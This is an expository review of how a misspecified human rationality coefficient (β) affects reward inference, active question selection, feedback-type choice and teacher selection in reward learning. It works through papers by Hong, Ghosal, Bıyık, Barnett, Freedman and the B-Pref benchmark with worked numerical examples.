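In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a small error in the assumed human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They measure model error by the KL divergence between the person's true action probabilities and the assumed ones, and reward error by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

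In the worst case, a small error in the model of the person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any task with continuous actions, any dataset and any assumed model, Hong and colleagues construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model, but whose inferred reward has a squared error of more than half the maximum possible. In their example, the person makes one decision, choosing an action between 0 and 1, and the reward has one parameter, θ. Low actions are best when θ is near 0, and high actions are best when it is near 1. The constructed person has a θ near 0 and behaves as the model predicts, except that they are a billion times as likely as the model predicts to choose an action within a tiny interval around 1. If the robot sees a single action of exactly 1, it infers a θ near 1.

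The interval can be so narrow that the person almost never acts within it. At a width of 10⁻¹², they would do so less than once in 1,000 tries. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is adversarial, since it places the person's quirk exactly where the data are. A wrong β changes the probabilities of all the actions smoothly, so it doesn't produce errors like this.

Their positive result requires the true and assumed models to be strongly log-concave. This means that if we plot the log-probability of any action against the reward parameters, the curve bends downwards everywhere by at least some amount c > 0. Then

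expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The average is over the states the person visits, with both models evaluated at the true reward. A small divergence means the true reward fits the data almost as well as the inferred one. Since the fit worsens quickly away from its peak, the two rewards must be close.

### Whether the bound covers a wrong β

The bound applies to any pair of models that meet its conditions, including pairs that differ only in β. Hong and colleagues work out special cases for people with the wrong discount factor or false beliefs about the effects of their actions, but not for a wrong β.

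Suppose a robot learns from comparisons between two options whose reward gap θ is unknown but lies between 0 and 2, and the true θ and β are both 1. If the robot assumes β = 1.25, it infers θ = 0.8 from unlimited data. The squared error is 0.04, and the bound on that error is 0.11. If it assumes β = 2, it infers θ = 0.5, the squared error is 0.25, and the bound is 2.3. The squared error can never exceed 1 here, so the bound is useless when β is wrong by a factor of two.

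Both robots still rank the better option higher. Hong and colleagues count a rescaled reward as an error, whereas Skalse and Abate count it as equivalent to the true one. A wrong β can therefore have a positive error in the first paper and be provably harmless in the second.

Comparisons don't meet the conditions when there are several unknown weights. A choice between two paths depends only on the difference in their total rewards, so some changes to the weights leave its probability the same. The log-probability is flat in those directions, so c is zero. The conditions therefore exclude comparisons on Ghosal and colleagues' four-colour grid.

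The bound also can't explain why overestimating β tends to be worse than underestimating it. Hong and colleagues assume that the correct model of the person would recover the true reward exactly from the available data. This assumption removes sampling error, but a robot that learns from five noisy responses is at risk because it may infer too much from a few mistakes.

### The Lunar Lander test

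To test their result with human data, Hong and colleagues had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward parameter was the pad's horizontal position. People often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a single policy to imitate all ten players and used it as the true model of human behaviour.

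They then gave the robot a series of assumed models, each a mixture of a near-optimal policy and the human policy. As the share of the human policy grew, both the divergence and the error in the pad's position fell, and no small error in the model caused a large error in the reward. This is encouraging, but the test was easier than learning from a new person, because the last model in the series was the policy that had generated the data and each dataset had 10,000 observations.

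The test also provides little evidence about β. Mixing a near-optimal policy with a human one reproduces some of the players' characteristic mistakes, such as drifting too little before landing. Lowering β would instead make every bad action more likely, including ones the players never took.

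## What a wrong fixed value does to the choice of questions

A robot that learns from people can often choose what to ask them. In active reward learning, it estimates how much each possible question would teach it about the reward, asks the one with the highest estimate, updates its belief and repeats. These estimates depend on β because the robot uses it to predict how the person might answer. A wrong β can therefore make the robot choose a less useful question before the person has given any feedback.

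Rescaling the reward can compensate for a wrong β during inference, but not when choosing questions. Before the first answer, the product of β and the reward depends only on the assumed β and the prior on the reward.

### How β affects expected information gain

The usual measure of a question's value is its expected information gain. For a question x, Ghosal and colleagues calculate

gain(x) = Σ P(θ) Σ P(c | x, θ) · log₂ [P(c | x, θ) / P(c | x)]

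where the outer sum runs over the candidate rewards θ and the inner sum over the possible responses c. P(θ) is the robot's current belief in each reward. P(c | x, θ) is the Boltzmann probability of a response under that reward, which is where β enters, and P(c | x) is the average of these probabilities over the robot's belief. Comparisons and e-stops have few enough possible responses for an exact sum. Demonstrations have too many, so the program samples a few for each reward.

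In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) write the same quantity as the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's reward. The second term measures how inconsistently the person would answer.

Suppose a robot considers two rewards equally likely. Option A scores 1 higher than option B under one reward, and 1 lower under the other. The robot can't predict which option the person will pick, so its uncertainty about the answer is one bit whatever β is. If β = 0.5, the person picks the option they prefer 62% of the time, which leaves 0.96 bits of uncertainty about the answer even when the reward is known. The question therefore gives the robot about 0.04 bits of information about the reward. If β = 5, the person picks the preferred option 99% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is 0.06 bits, and the question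 gives 0.94 bits. The robot would need more than 20 answers from the first person to learn as much as from one answer by the second.

When β times the gap is small, the gain grows roughly with the square of that product. In this example, a robot that assumes β = 1 when the true value is 0.1 overestimates the value of the question by a factor of about 90.

### Demonstrations or comparisons

β also affects which kind of feedback is most useful, even when a person is equally reliable at all of them. Ghosal and colleagues gave demonstrations, comparisons and e-stops the same β on their coloured grid, then calculated the information gain from the best available question of each kind. Demonstrations were the most informative at high β, but comparisons overtook them at low β.

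Ghosal and colleagues explain this with a toy model in which many of the available options reveal little about the reward. For example, suppose a passenger cares about only one feature of a car journey, either its speed or the volume of the music, and wants either a lot of it or very little, so there are four possible rewards. The passenger's 40 options are four extreme ones (very fast, very slow, very loud and very quiet) and nine mild ones in each of the same four directions. An extreme option is worth 1 to a passenger who wants it and −1 to one who wants the opposite. A mild option is worth 0.2 or −0.2, and any option that concerns the other feature is worth 0.1.

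| β | Demonstration (a choice among all 40 options) | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 bits | 0.24 bits |
| 5 | 1.39 bits | 0.94 bits |

At β = 1, the passenger picks a mild option 88% of the time, and the robot learns little from it. A comparison between very fast and very slow removes the mild options. At β = 5, the passenger picks an extreme option 73% of the time, and it is nearly always the one they most want. That choice can identify one reward out of four, which gives up to two bits of information. A comparison gives at most one bit because it has only two possible answers.

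The switch happens between β = 3 and β = 4 in this example and near β = 1 in Ghosal and colleagues' version. They consider only comparisons between opposite extremes, which have another weakness because the robot may ask about a feature the person doesn't care about. This can't happen with a single feature, and comparisons are then better at any finite positive β.

The crossover suggests that the common rule of thumb, to begin with demonstrations and then refine the reward with comparisons, is wrong for people who demonstrate poorly. However, Ghosal and colleagues measured the gain per question, not per minute, and a demonstration usually takes longer than a comparison. The crossover also comes entirely from simulated people who follow the Boltzmann formula, so it remains a prediction about real people.

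### Choosing questions and interpreting answers

Ghosal and colleagues separated β's two roles, choosing questions and interpreting answers. They gave simulated people a different β for each kind of feedback and tested four robots. One used the correct values for both roles, one only for choosing questions, one only for interpreting answers, and one for neither. Where a robot didn't use the correct values, it assumed one default β for every kind of feedback.

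| True β for demonstrations, comparisons and e-stops | Default β | Role in which the correct β mattered more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 10 and 1 | 1 | Choosing questions |
| 1, 0.5 and 0.1 | 10 | Interpreting answers |

With the values in the first row, demonstrations are almost random and comparisons are very reliable. A robot that assumes β = 1 for everything can't account for this difference, so it may waste questions on demonstrations. If it chooses its questions using the correct values, it asks for comparisons. Interpreting the answers with β = 1 then does little harm, because that value is too low for comparisons and only makes the robot's inferences more cautious.

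With the values in the second row, a robot that assumes β = 10 for everything still asks mostly for demonstrations, as expected from the crossover. Demonstrations happen to be the person's most reliable feedback, so the wrong β leads to a good choice of question. But the robot then treats the demonstrations as far more reliable than they are, and becomes overconfident in the wrong reward.

Ghosal and colleagues also tested a case in which the default β was too high for every kind of feedback and comparisons were the most informative kind. The correct β was again very important for choosing questions, because the robot needed it to ask for comparisons. It mattered more for interpreting the answers than in the first case, because the default now overstated how reliable the answers were.

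A default harms the choice of questions most when it keeps the robot from identifying the best kind of feedback, and it harms interpretation most when it is far too high for the feedback the robot requests. These tests used simulated people and gave the robot their exact coefficients, and the user study didn't test the coefficient's effects on choosing questions and interpreting feedback separately.

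### Near-ties and hard questions

Even when the robot only asks for comparisons, a wrong β can change which pair of options it shows. Suppose it considers four rewards equally likely and can ask one of two questions:

- **Close question:** two of the rewards favour A over B by 0.5, and the other two favour B by 0.5.
- **Clear question:** one of the rewards favours C over D by 2, and the other three favour D by 2.

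| Question | Information gain at β = 10 | Information gain at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.94 bits | 0.04 bits |
| Clear | 0.81 bits | 0.37 bits |

A robot that assumes β = 10 asks the close question, because that question splits the four rewards evenly and the robot expects a reliable answer. If the person's β is really 1, they will pick the option they prefer only 62% of the time, and the clear question would have given more than eight times as much information. A robot that makes the opposite mistake, assuming β = 1 when the true value is 10, loses much less. It asks the clear question and gets 0.81 bits instead of 0.94.

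Bıyık and colleagues studied the same problem in a popular method called volume removal, which favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict. The method gives two identical options the highest score, because the robot predicts a 50–50 split, although the answer would reveal nothing. Information gain avoids this by subtracting the person's own uncertainty. But as the assumed β goes to infinity, that uncertainty disappears for any two options that differ at all in reward, so near-ties again score as well as clear choices.

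The researchers compared the two methods in experiments with people. Fifteen participants answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about a real robot called Fetch. Each sequence had 30 questions, 15 from each method in random order, and participants didn't know which method had produced each question.

Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer pairs that they couldn't tell apart, a difference that was significant in the two simulated tasks. In those two tasks, participants then saw the behaviour that the robot had learned from each set of questions, and they preferred the behaviour learned through information gain (p < 0.05).

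This is good evidence that the choice of questions affects how hard people find them and how well the robot learns. It is only indirect evidence about β, because both methods used β = 1 throughout. The ease ratings also don't measure how often participants answered wrongly. Nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so the researchers could count wrong answers only for simulated users. Those users made fewer mistakes with information gain, especially on early questions.

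An "About Equal" button makes near-ties less harmful. Bıyık and colleagues model it with a parameter δ, the smallest difference a person can perceive:

P(pick A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + r(B) − r(A)))

The formula for B is the same with A and B swapped, and "About Equal" takes the remaining probability. With δ = 1, someone whose options differ by 2 picks the better one 73% of the time, the worse one 5% of the time, and "About Equal" otherwise. Without the button, they would pick the worse one 12% of the time. In simulations, the button consistently reduced the number of wrong answers. The "About Equal" answers were also informative, and discarding them slowed learning in three of the four tasks.

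β also affects when a robot stops asking. Bıyık and colleagues prove that it should stop when no remaining question is worth more than it costs. Suppose each question costs the equivalent of 0.1 bits, and the robot faces the earlier choice between two opposite rewards with a gap of 1. If it knows that β = 0.5, it doesn't ask, because the answer is worth only 0.04 bits. If it assumes β = 5, it asks once, becomes 99% sure of a conclusion that has a 62% chance of being right, and stops, because it now values a second answer at only 0.04 bits.

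A robot could avoid relying on a fixed β by treating it as another unknown. Bıyık and colleagues derive two ways to do this. The first chooses questions that are informative about the reward, averaged over the possible values of β. The second takes less computation and chooses questions that are informative about the reward and β together. The robot may therefore use some questions to learn how noisy the person is, which is useful only insofar as it helps the robot learn the reward. The researchers tested the second method in simulation with an unknown δ, but not with an unknown β.

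### Choosing whom to ask

When several people share a reward, the robot can also choose which of them to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the robot knows each teacher's β. For each question, the robot picks the teacher whose answer it expects to most improve its belief about the reward. The most reliable teacher is not always the best choice, because a teacher's mistakes reveal how large the reward gap between the options is.

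The table gives the expected information gain for two kinds of uncertainty. In the first row, the robot doesn't know which option is better. In the second, it knows which is better but not whether the gap is 0.5 or 3.

| What the robot doesn't know | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which option is better, with a gap of 1 | 0.002 bits | 0.16 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Whether the gap is 0.5 or 3 | 0.003 bits | 0.13 bits | 0.003 bits |

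A teacher with β = 10 almost always picks the better option at either gap, so their answers can't distinguish the two gaps. A teacher with β = 0.1 answers almost at random in both cases.

In Barnett and colleagues' simulations, the robot learned from 21 teachers, with β between 0 and 4, how much people valued three features of a restaurant. It did better when it selected teachers by the expected improvement than when it always asked the most reliable teacher, chose at random, or always asked a teacher with β = 1. It tended to select reliable teachers at first, to learn which restaurants were better, and less reliable ones later, to learn how much better they were.

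These results depend on the scale of the rewards. The weights ranged from −10 to 10 and two features ranged from 1 to 10, so a typical pair of restaurants differed in reward by about 30. At that gap, even a teacher with β = 0.2 is right more than 99% of the time. If most pairs were close in reward, the less reliable teachers' answers would be much less informative.

The method also needs accurate values of β, since the same error rate implies a different gap for each value. The researchers acknowledge that assuming known coefficients is a limitation, and they didn't test how much errors in them would matter.

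Asking also takes time that a system could spend acting. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) lets the learner decide at each step whether to act or to ask a particular teacher, using a planning algorithm that looks several steps ahead. In the main example, a system recommends conferences to a student without seeing how relevant the papers are. It can instead spend a day asking one of three professors, with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50, to compare two types of paper.

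In simulations of 20 such problems, the system did better when it could choose which professor to ask than when it was assigned one at random. With random assignment, it usually failed to identify the best conference. This mainly shows that it helps to avoid people who answer almost at random. In the paper's example, relevance scores range from 1 to 8, so the professor with β = 0.01 is right only 52% of the time even on the easiest comparison.

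The paper suggests that this professor can sometimes be more useful than the one with β = 50, because their mistakes reveal the size of a gap. That can't matter much here, because the system would need about 40,000 answers to distinguish a gap of 3 from a gap of 1 (a 50.7% rate of correct answers from a 50.2% rate), and each simulation lasted only 1,000 steps.

The paper's 2026 revision also estimates the teachers' coefficients, up to a common scale, from how often each prefers the same item in the same pair. In a test with true values of 0.01 and 1, the researchers rescaled the estimates so that the larger was 1 and found a mean squared error of 0.061. They call this accurate, but it corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25. The rescaling usually removes any error in the larger coefficient, so most of the remaining error is in the smaller one, whose true value is 0.01.

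Neither study of teacher selection involved people. Freedman and colleagues include a case study with real data, but its "teachers" are COVID-19 tests, whose β values are based on published accuracy figures.

With real people, choosing teachers by their estimated β could also exclude minority preferences. Freedman and colleagues warn that biased estimates might lead a system to ask some demographic groups too rarely. If the model assumes that all raters share one reward, a rater who consistently wants something unusual gets a low β. The system may then stop asking that rater and miss the answers that could correct the mistake.

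### The simulated teachers in B-Pref

Researchers often test question-selection methods on simulated teachers, so their results depend on the mistakes those teachers make. *B-Pref* defines six teachers, five of which differ from a perfect one in a single respect:

| Teacher | β | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Infinite | Always prefers the segment with more reward |
| Stoc | 1 | Makes random errors, more often when the gap is small |
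| Mistake | Infinite | Reverses 10% of its answers |
| Skip | Infinite | Doesn't answer if neither segment has enough reward |
| Equal | Infinite | Calls two segments equal if their rewards are close |
| Myopic | Infinite | Gives each earlier step 10% less weight than the next |

The benchmark therefore tests a wide range of error types but only one finite β. The paper's two learning algorithms did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, but often badly with Mistake and Stoc.

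The choice of teacher also determines whether a test can show the harm from asking hard questions. Oracle answers near-ties perfectly, and Mistake is wrong 10% of the time however large the gap between the options is. An algorithm that overestimates β and asks too many close questions would lose little with either teacher, but it would get nearly random answers from Stoc. *RIME* (2024), a later method for learning from noisy preferences, reuses the Oracle, Equal and Mistake teachers, none of which has a finite β.

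*B-Pref* compared several ways of choosing questions for a task in which a four-legged robot learns to walk. The best methods chose pairs for which the learner's predictions were least certain. With the Equal teacher, these methods got more "equal" answers than the others but still produced better walking.

Near-ties can thus be useful when the teacher can say that two options are about equally good, because the learner then knows that their rewards are close. If the teacher has to pick one, the answer would be nearly random, and a learner that assumes too high a β would mistake it for a clear preference.
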